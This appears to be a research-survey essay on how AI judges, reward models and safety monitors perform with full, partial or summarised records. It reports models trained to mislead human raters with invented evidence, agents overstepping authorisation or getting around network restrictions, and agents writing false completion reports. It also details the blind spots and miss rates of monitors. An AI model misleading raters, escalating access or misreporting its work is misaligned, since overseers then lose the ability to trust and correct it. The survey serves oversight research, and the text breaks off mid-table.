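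For the noodles, scoring by the low end would probably penalize peanut sauce for everyone. That would be safer, but users without an allergy would lose a sauce they like. If the missing fact is in the conversation, it is better to let the reward model use the conversation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proposes a version of this for systems whose current observation doesn't reveal their full state. The reward model receives a belief about the state, computed from the whole history. Computing that belief requires a model of how the system changes, and any errors in that model carry over into the rewards.

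### Training against hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training makes errors harder for people to detect. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B to answer questions about stories and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. People then judged answers that the models gave before and after training, using 250 problems for each task.

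For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They were given the model's answer, its argument and the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

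The story model trained against one of two reward models. One was based on judgments of similar question-answering arguments, and the other on general chat preferences. The programming model received a reward for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their work more often. The false approvals in the table are wrong answers that raters accepted, counted only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

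| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, question-answering reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters also put in at least as much effort. Story raters used the full three minutes both times, and program raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

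The trained story model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models were correct more often and their wrong answers misled raters much less often.

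### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found from the code that the story reward models had never received the story during training. They received only the question, the two options and the model's response, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it against the story. The model being trained received a story cut to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

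Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1. They gave the full story to both the model and its reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The critics regard the missing text as a serious bug that probably inflated the original results, though they accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

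The critics are right that this was not the ordinary training the 2024 paper appeared to describe. But because the story was missing, the experiment also tests what a model learns from a judge with a partial view, and the repeat shows how much accuracy can drop when the text is missing. The repeat can't separate the effect on the reward model from the effect on the model being trained, because both lost the text together.

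The repeat also doesn't settle whether the newer model learned to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, and didn't find it even with the text missing. But a model whose accuracy stays at chance can still become more persuasive, and they didn't repeat the study with human raters. Nobody else seems to have done so with a current model. The programming result is also uncertain, because training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

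### Failures that move out of view

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion also raised success, but wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

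Failures can become harder to detect even if nobody trains against the judge. In another experiment the paper describes, researchers adjusted a robot's controller using only successes verified by the simulator. The success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before the adjustment, an AI judge that looked at images accepted 31.1% of "hover" failures, in which the object was left hanging instead of resting on the tray. Afterward, it accepted 50.0% of those that remained. More of them were now below the tray's rim, where the judge accepted 148 of 160.

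The judge had not changed, but so few hovers remained that the share of all runs in which it accepted one fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. The adjustment was a clear improvement overall. But a developer who relied on the judge's miss rate from before the adjustment would have underestimated how many of the remaining hovers it was accepting.

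## Do judges do better when shown the whole record?

Training on a partial view can teach a model to hide its failures. Showing the judge everything is the obvious remedy, but it can make judgments worse because judges often fail to ignore what they don't need. The raters of film recommendations agreed less about usefulness when they saw seven earlier messages than when they saw three, and Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code did worse when it could read the whole session.

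### A harmful passage in a long text

A judge could fail on a long record because the evidence is a tiny part of it, or because the judge handles any long text badly. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates these two causes for guardrails, which are small monitors that label an assistant's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Its test, SafetyNIAH (for "needle in a haystack"), places a short passage with a known label inside neutral Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. The researchers first removed any Wikipedia text that one of several guardrails marked as unsafe, so the filler shouldn't cause an alarm by itself.

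In a second version, they filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, so the text still got longer but nothing diluted the evidence.

| Text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Recall fell by 51 points when the evidence was diluted and by 18 when only the length grew, so dilution probably caused most of the drop. The split is approximate, because many copies give a guardrail many chances to detect the harm, which may hide some of the effect of length.

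These are averages over 15 guardrails (two models count twice, at a strict and a loose setting), and individual guardrails differed widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to 0.1%. WildGuard was slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words, so a test on short texts would not have revealed the problem. False alarms would have revealed little either, since on average the guardrails passed harmless texts about as often at the longest length as at the shortest.

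Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside six of the guardrails. A language model gives each token a weight, called attention, that controls how much the token influences the next step, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a guardrail gives each word of a 100-word harmful passage 100 times the attention it gives a neutral word. The passage's share of all attention at the shortest and longest lengths is then

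$$\frac{100\times100}{100\times100+156}\approx0.98,\qquad \frac{100\times100}{100\times100+32{,}668}\approx0.23$$

The guardrail still gives much more weight to the right words than to the others, but there are so many others that the passage loses three quarters of its influence. These numbers are invented, but in the six real guardrails, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 over the same range.

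The researchers also showed the six guardrails only the harmful passage from texts of about 8,000 words or more, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead showed only an equal amount of random filler from each text, the guardrails flagged 24.0% of the texts. Shortening the text therefore helped only when the harmful passage remained, and a developer normally doesn't know in advance where that passage is.

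SafetyNIAH's passages are unrelated to the surrounding text, unlike most harmful messages in real conversations. But the six guardrails' recall also fell, from 68.7% to 27.3%, when the filler came from real chats instead of Wikipedia. A bigger reservation is that the guardrails are small models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, trained almost entirely on short text.

### Checking the text in pieces

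The simplest fix Chen and colleagues propose is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece separately, and flag the text if any piece is flagged. They choose the piece size based on the text's length and leave some texts whole. This raised the six guardrails' average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 64.9 to 82.0. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and at the longest length it took about three times as much processing.

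Splitting a text into more pieces raises the false alarm rate because a guardrail can wrongly flag any piece. On texts of 32,768 words, guardrails raised false alarms on 34.9% of harmless texts when they checked 64 pieces of 512 words, and on 75.5% when they checked 512 pieces of 64 words. If its errors were independent, a guardrail that wrongly flagged one piece in 500 would still raise a false alarm on about 64% of harmless texts split into 512 pieces.

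Ordinary text might cause more false alarms than this, because nobody has screened it in advance as the researchers screened their filler.

A second repair sharpens the attention of the few parts of the model that focus most on harmful passages. It raised F1 less, to 76.4, but increased the false-alarm rate only to 21.9%. Unlike splitting the text, it requires access to the model's internals.

Splitting a text into pieces also means the judge sees only part of it at a time. If the nut allergy is in one piece and the peanut sauce in another, each piece looks harmless on its own and the guardrail passes both. The method works for threats and insults, which a judge can recognise wherever they occur. But a judge that sees one piece at a time can't find a contradiction between turns 5 and 11, or tell that an agent broke an instruction it received 40 steps earlier.

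### The same evidence in a longer session

Xu tested how session length affects monitors' ability to detect a fault that requires a comparison. The monitors had to detect whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's personal detail. Xu varied the session length from 2 turns to 64 by adding tool calls and their results, and the detail appeared halfway through.

Monitors that read a single run had average scores between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Showing them the whole run couldn't improve their scores, because 64 turns of a single run contain no more evidence of the leak than two turns do.

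Other monitors received a second run, in which the other customer's data had been changed, and the rule for comparing the two values. They averaged 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns, but no individual monitor showed such a mild decline. Between 2 and 64 turns, five of the seven held steady or improved by up to 9 points, while Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points. Those two had been near-perfect on short sessions, with scores that didn't set them apart from the others, but Xu describes them as barely better than chance on long ones.

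The rule also made more difference in longer sessions. Monitors with two runs and no rule averaged 65.8% on single exchanges and 55.9% at 16 turns.

### Reward models and inputs of 128,000 tokens

Qwen 2.5 72B handled long contexts much better in another test. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models a question, a long context and two responses, and measured how often they chose the better response. Most were generative reward models, which write a verdict and an explanation instead of just giving a score. The contexts ran to 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 95,000 English words.

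| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J 7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J 7B, after training on long inputs | 65.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |

Guessing would score 50% if every verdict were usable. On long inputs, many models stopped following the required format, and unusable answers counted as wrong. Con-J was built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and mostly stopped working as a judge beyond that, so its 0.8% score doesn't mean it preferred the worse response 99% of the time.

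Qwen's and Gemini's scores rise with context length, which is odd because a longer context shouldn't make a comparison easier. The cases at 128,000 tokens may simply be easier, so it is safer to compare different models at the same length than to compare one model's scores at different lengths. The correct answers are also imperfect, because Tang and colleagues ranked the responses with automatic measures, such as word overlap between a summary and a reference answer. A careful judge could reasonably disagree with some of the rankings.

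To train a reward model on long inputs, the researchers needed correct verdicts about long contexts, which even strong models give unreliably. They picked out the parts of the context that bear on the question and had a strong model judge from those alone. They then put the rest of the context back and trained the reward model to reach the same verdict from the full text. A second stage trained the reward model to give verdicts that match its own explanations.

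The two stages raised Con-J's average score across all lengths from 30.7% to 58.4% and left its accuracy on RewardBench, a test with short inputs, almost unchanged. They raised Qwen 3 8B's average score from 38.4% to 62.1%, but its RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. Two ordinary reward models, which output a number and so can't get the format wrong, gained only about 2 points from similar training data.

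Newer judges do better on this benchmark but still make many mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on 243 of the benchmark's cases, each up to 64,000 tokens long. GPT-5.6 was right in 82.7% of them with reasoning and 81.3% without. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%, although Opus had been the most accurate judge on a set of short but difficult comparisons, at 94.7%. Unanswered cases again counted as errors. Two other models scored about 46%, largely because they couldn't accept inputs over 32,000 tokens.

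### A more specific question

Judges given the whole record can fail even when it is short. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested two judges on MultiChallenge, whose conversations average about 1,200 words. The judge given the whole conversation agreed with human raters only about 37% of the time, compared with 94% for the judge given a yes-or-no question and the final response. The first judge's agreement ranged from 31% in cases that tested whether an assistant would contradict itself to 44% in cases about keeping to an instruction. The second judge's agreement was between 92% and 95% for every kind of case.

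The published figures also show that the first judge erred mostly by passing bad responses. The assistants failed about 77% of the tests and passed 23%. The judge disagreed with the raters about 63% of the time, and even if it had wrongly failed every good response, that would account for only 23 of those 63 points. The other 40 must be bad responses that it passed, which is at least half of all the failures. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that the judge had the same weakness as the assistants, so a model that overlooks the allergy when writing a dessert recipe may overlook it again when grading one.

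Their comparison gave the second judge both a better question and a shorter view, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Xu's hint to check whether a value suited its field changed only the instructions and closed 61% of the gap to the best possible score, so the question alone can matter a great deal.

The 94% average is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only tests whose yes-or-no question 2024 models could answer. The tests were slow to write, taking people 74 minutes each when they started from a machine-written draft and 154 minutes without one.

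A language model can write the questions instead, but stronger judges seem to gain little from them. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. Haiku 5.5 wrote three to six yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and the decision models answered these along with six general ones. On a test of instruction following, this raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points. Only one of the five strongest models gained significantly, and on only one of the five tests. The prompts were mostly short, so a specific question might still help a strong judge find a remark from twelve turns earlier.

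Giving the decision models a correct answer to compare against helped more. GPT-5.6 wrote one for each problem, and the models only had to judge whether a response's final answer agreed with it. On problems that mostly have a single right answer, 11 of the 14 models reached 90% to 93% accuracy, up from between 69% and 85%. But on a broader test, the same method lowered the accuracy of the two best models by 5 and 8 points, perhaps because agreement with one answer is a poor standard when several are good.

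### Leaving things out on purpose

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the tool results from its Claude Code monitor to protect it from persuasion and hostile instructions. The company also argues that the monitor rarely needs the results. If an agent tries to send passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, the action is wrong whatever the agent had read. A separate program reads the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

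The monitor works in two stages, and both stages receive the same input. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second reasons through the case before making the final decision. Read-only actions and edits within the user's project skip both stages.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
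|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions are 52 real cases in which an agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. The leaks are 1,000 invented attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and these rates still apply. Out of 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones but also block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 dangerous actions and block about 400 harmless ones. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so 400 wrong blocks are tolerable, but 8,500 would make the agent tiresome to use.

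The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Somebody also noticed all 52, either when an employee refused the action or in a later review. The monitor may miss a larger share of the cases that nobody notices.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The monitor already had both the request and the command, so a fuller record wouldn't obviously have helped. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

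Anthropic says the fuller view gave worse results because the extra text makes a session harder to follow and gives the agent more chance to present its actions in a good light. It doesn't publish the scores for the fuller view. It also reports adding the prose and the tool results together, so the harm might come from only one of them. The monitor still needs the user's messages to distinguish an unwanted deletion from a requested one. Without them, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked too much.

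The drawback of this design is that the monitor can't check whether an identifier such as "job abc123" came from a database query or was made up. In the cooking example, the monitor's input would include the allergy and an order for peanuts. But if the agent ordered "noodle kit 4417" and the ingredients were listed only on the grocer's page, the monitor would have no basis for flagging the order.

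By August 2026, Anthropic had put some context back. When the agent is about to run a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor now sees which files have changed. When the agent is about to upload code, the monitor sees whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It also has explicit rules about which data may go where. The added facts about the agent's surroundings don't rely on the agent's own account. For the noodle kit, the equivalent would be looking up its ingredients and showing the monitor those without the rest of the grocer's page.

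Anthropic made most of these changes after Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set it hadn't. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The monitor's rules changed along with what it was shown, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a few well-chosen facts appear to have helped a monitor that did worse with the full transcript.

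### Reading everything, including the reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, including the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. It covers 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and the more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

With this view, the monitor can answer the question about job abc123 by looking for the query that returned the identifier. It can also see why an agent did something. If an agent deletes a folder, its reasoning may show that it had checked for a backup, or that it had noticed a restriction and decided to work around it. OpenAI reports that its agents are sometimes too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, and a judge that sees only the final command could easily mistake that for ordinary work.

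OpenAI's monitor reads long sessions that contain the agent's own justifications, the same problems that led Anthropic to limit what its own monitor sees. OpenAI uses one of its most capable models and also runs other monitors, including older models, over each session, which gives some protection if a model tends to be lenient with a copy of itself. Reading the agent's reasoning helps only as long as it reflects what the agent is going to do. OpenAI considers its current models' reasoning easy to monitor, but that could change with later models.

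The two monitors also have different jobs. Anthropic's has to decide before each risky action, for a very large number of customers, and a false alarm interrupts their work. OpenAI's alerts people inside the company, so it has time to read more, and a person can discard a false alarm. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. Monitoring actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent's reasoning conceals its purpose, and monitoring reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before any action looks harmful.

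Nobody seems to have tested judges with and without the whole record on the same sessions. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own, along with others. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses faults, because any that the employees also overlooked would not appear in the comparison.

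## How well does a summary replace the record?

OpenAI's monitor can read whole sessions, but a company that wants to know what one customer's agent did over several weeks may have hundreds of sessions to check, too many to fit into a single request to a judge. Summaries would fit, but then the judge depends on what the summariser kept.

### Summarising the summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Some of that misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, a single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

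The method works like this:

1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
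3. The instructions define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports its staff should read.
4. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harms they don't describe, which is how the monitor caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

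In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books in stages. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries until one was left. One advantage was that a person could check any one step without reading the book.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor faults. The reports on overall usage are harder to check because they contain more inference. Reviewers found these reports highly reliable, but opened the underlying interactions only after a report had pointed to misuse. This procedure exposes false alarms but reveals little about misuse that the reports left out. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research, and Anthropic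 uses it alongside ordinary classifiers.

### How much survives two stages

Suppose each stage keeps a decisive detail 90% of the time, and the omissions are independent. After two stages the detail survives with probability

$$0.9\times0.9=0.81$$

and after three stages with probability 0.73.

Suppose the user in the cooking example mentions the nut allergy in one conversation and gets the peanut sauce recipe in another. A judge who reads only the final report needs both facts. Each has an 81% chance of reaching the report, so both reach it about 66% of the time. If the two facts were in the same conversation, the summariser could record them as one ("gave a peanut recipe to a user with a nut allergy"), which would have an 81% chance of reaching the report. But to write this, the summariser must already have identified the fault, which is the judge's job.

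The loss also lowers the ceiling on balanced accuracy. If the full record settles every case, TV is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. If the decisive facts reach the report 66% of the time, and every other report looks the same as a report on a faultless case, TV falls to 0.66 and the ceiling to 83%.

A click farm is much easier to detect from summaries. If 400 interactions involve clicking on advertisements and a tenth of the summaries omit this, 360 still mention it. Staged summaries therefore work better for detecting repeated activity, which is what Anthropic built them for, than for preserving a single remark about an allergy.

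The 90% figure is invented, and the real rate depends on the kind of detail and on the summariser's instructions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the software that runs agents, lists instructions and decisions among the hardest things to recover from a summary. It warns that free-form summaries drop constraints, and suggests quoting constraints exactly under fixed headings. The example prompts in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) tell the summariser to record exactly what someone said, not just that a topic came up. A summary that says only "The user discussed dietary needs" is accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone judge the recipe.

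If every stage copies the user's words about the allergy exactly, the losses stop multiplying. But someone has to decide beforehand that statements about allergies should be copied this way.

Summaries can also add false certainty. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents that worked from summaries answered more often but less accurately, and some of the summaries stated uncertain things as definite. The paper tested agents, but summaries could mislead a judge in the same way.

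### Notes that follow a user between conversations

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, are much narrower. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not mention a nut allergy.

These notes go to the model that answers the user, not to a separate judge. OpenAI's results therefore show how ChatGPT responds, and a judge given the same notes might do better or worse.

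| Reported improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If 40% of responses were safe before, a 50% improvement could mean 60% or 90%. The update also included training in how to use context, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement, especially within one conversation, where the earlier messages were already available.

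Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality average could come from many small errors or a few serious ones. The scores also cover only notes that were written, so they can't be used to find conversations that should have produced a note but didn't.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later system that reduces the record much further. It automatically monitors across related interactions for business customers whose content OpenAI's staff may not read, and it shows staff only an alert's category and severity. Staff can't check the alert against the interactions unless the customer chooses to share them, whereas Anthropic's reviewers can open the interactions a report cites.

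### Judges that read only the summary

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's method on agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Their ordinary monitors judged the run step by step and flagged the task if any step looked malicious. Summarising the steps and then judging the overall pattern improved detection by up to 13%. This makes sense because a step such as copying photographs into an upload folder looks like a backup when judged on its own.

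But the detection score counts only malicious tasks, so it ignores false alarms. Also, the comparison is with judging steps, so it doesn't show how a summary compares with the whole record.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with full records. Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, summarised each agent run without being given the rules that would be checked later. The same model then judged whether the run broke a given rule, using either a prose summary or the run itself. The scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

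| What the judge checked | Summary only | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against a single action, office and personal tasks | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Rules that combine several facts, same tasks | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Rules against a single action, customer service | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| Sabotage while operating a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The summaries did significantly better on four of the eight sets of rules about recorded actions, with no significant difference on the other four. Much of the gain on combined facts came from a rule against emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned.

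A summary can't contain more evidence than the run, so the judge must have been using the run badly. When Nagarajan and colleagues had the judge list the relevant actions before deciding, they no longer found a significant difference between using the summary and using the run. Apparently the summary had helped by already picking out some of those actions. I expect a stronger judge to gain less from a summary, though even a 31-billion-parameter model reading whole runs scored only 0.713 on the combined facts.

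The summaries failed where they left out the evidence. In computer use, most of that evidence was in file contents and command outputs. Adding back every action that changed something raised the score from about 0.75 to 0.855, but the judge then had to read nearly as much as the whole run. Summaries also did worse on rules about what a message contained, such as a ban on sharing private information, and they sometimes did not record whether the agent or the user had taken an action.

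Nagarajan and colleagues also checked whether summaries kept the key detail of 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Prose summaries kept the detail with its action 71% of the time, while summaries by the same model under fixed headings did so 30% of the time. One of the summaries with headings merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount, so nobody could have checked it against a spending limit. Headings evidently don't help unless they require the right details. If a further stage kept 71% of the details in the prose summaries, about half of the original details would remain.

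The main argument for summaries is that they can save tokens. Checking one run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a summary, including those used to write it, and 240,000 without one. For a single rule, using a summary took slightly more tokens than rereading the run.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

A developer who already knows the question can have the summariser answer it, for example by listing everything the user has said about food and every ingredient the assistant suggested. This should preserve the allergy better than a general summary would. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test summaries written for a known rule. A targeted summary can still go wrong, as happened when Siro and colleagues' crowd workers were given GPT-4's statements of what film-seekers wanted.

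Neither a general summary nor a targeted one protects against a failure that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose a grocer announces in September that "noodle kit 4417" contains undeclared peanuts, and a company wants to know which users with peanut allergies its agent bought the kit for in June. A general summary from June might say only that the agent ordered ingredients for dinner. A summary written to catch allergy mistakes might list the allergy and the declared ingredients but leave out the kit's number, which wasn't needed to compare the two. Anthropic's instruction to flag unlisted harms worked for explosives because buying their ingredients looks alarming, whereas the noodle kit looked harmless in June.

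Summaries can still help people find unexpected behaviour if the summaries contain some sign of it. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that groups agents' actions by similarity and ranks them for review. On one set of coding runs, the first confirmed problem ranked 3rd when the tool worked from summaries and 31st when it worked from the raw text. Summaries remove vocabulary specific to a task or tool, which may otherwise dominate the grouping.

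Anthropic used staged summaries to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the summaries and rated each for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read a selection. The most notable finding was that Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. In about 0.2% of training episodes, the review tool flagged a broader pattern in which the model escalated its access after being blocked. That figure can't include cases the summaries left out.

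### When the agent writes its own summary

The easiest summary to get is the report an agent writes when it finishes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

Many misleading reports describe real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked. A judge who read only the report would have seen reassuring claims, most of them true.

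Anthropic reports far lower rates for its own models during training. On a shared set of training environments, the final report contradicted what the model had done in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, while Yang and colleagues count any unsupported claim, so the two results are compatible.

A judge can catch most of these claims when it has the record as well as the report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they had it check each claim for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Because the same team labelled the test reports, the labels may have favoured its own list of errors, but the gain fits the earlier evidence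 that judges do better with specific questions.

Checking a report's claims can't reveal everything that is missing from it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that validated their results circularly on synthetic data. The final report showed no sign of this, so the judge needed the execution log and the files to detect it.

A small, independent record is sometimes enough to check a claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge gets the agent's report and a software-compiled list of the files whose contents the agent received. If the agent claims to have read a file in full but the file isn't on the list, the judge can reject the claim without reading the run. The list can't show whether the agent correctly described the files that are on it.

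## Can a judge look up what it was not shown?

A summary is written before anyone knows the question, so it may leave out details that later turn out to matter. A judge that can search the full records can still find them. For example, if a company keeps its agents' full records from June, it can search them in September for "noodle kit 4417" and find every order, even though nobody had a reason to care about that number in June.

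### Two searches for the same allergy

A judge that can search starts with the response and perhaps the last few messages. It then works through a loop:

1. It writes a question about the response.
2. It turns the question into a search query and runs it on the record.
3. It reads the passages that the search found.
4. It gives a verdict, or goes back and searches again.

Suppose the judge sees turns 12 to 14 of the cooking conversation, which end with the peanut sauce recipe.

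| Step | A search that works | A search that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could any ingredient harm this user? | Is this the kind of sauce the user wanted? |
| Query | "allergy", "peanut" | "noodles", "quick" |
| Passages read | Turn 2 | Turns 12 and 13 |
| Verdict | Dangerous | Good answer |

Both questions are sensible, and the judge in the last column answers its own question correctly. It can even report that it checked the record.

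A search can also miss a relevant message because of how the user worded it. A keyword search for "allergy" won't find "peanuts put me in hospital once". A search that compares meanings might find that sentence, but might also rank it below a dozen other remarks about food.

Search results can also mislead a judge who doesn't open them. An excerpt that reads "allergic to peanuts" could come from a sentence about the user's sister. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), which evaluates how agents use their stored memories, gives its judge one tool for searching and another for reading. The judge can use excerpts to decide which records to open, but a record counts as examined only once the judge has read it.

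Searching the record can't raise a judge's maximum accuracy above what the whole record allows. To go higher, the judge needs evidence from outside the record, such as the stored address that let Xu's monitors catch every leak.

### Inspecting files, databases and screens

In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues introduced the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for a judge that uses tools to gather its own evidence, and they tested the idea on programming tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) applied it to web research. One tool extracts a claim, such as a price, from the agent's answer, and another checks it against a screenshot of the page the agent cited.

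*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison between judges that can look things up and judges that only read. It contains 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, the judge could browse the web. In one case, an agent had to name films released on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge opened the cited pages to compare the dates. For the other tasks, Shi, Wang and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the judge could then open the files, query the database or operate the screen.

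Shi and colleagues tested two models in full, with and without tools. Their main measure was the F1 score for recognising successful work rather than faults. The error rates in the table are averages over seven kinds of task.

| Judge | F1 | Failed work passed | Successful work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, reading only | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
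| DeepSeek V3.2, reading only | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
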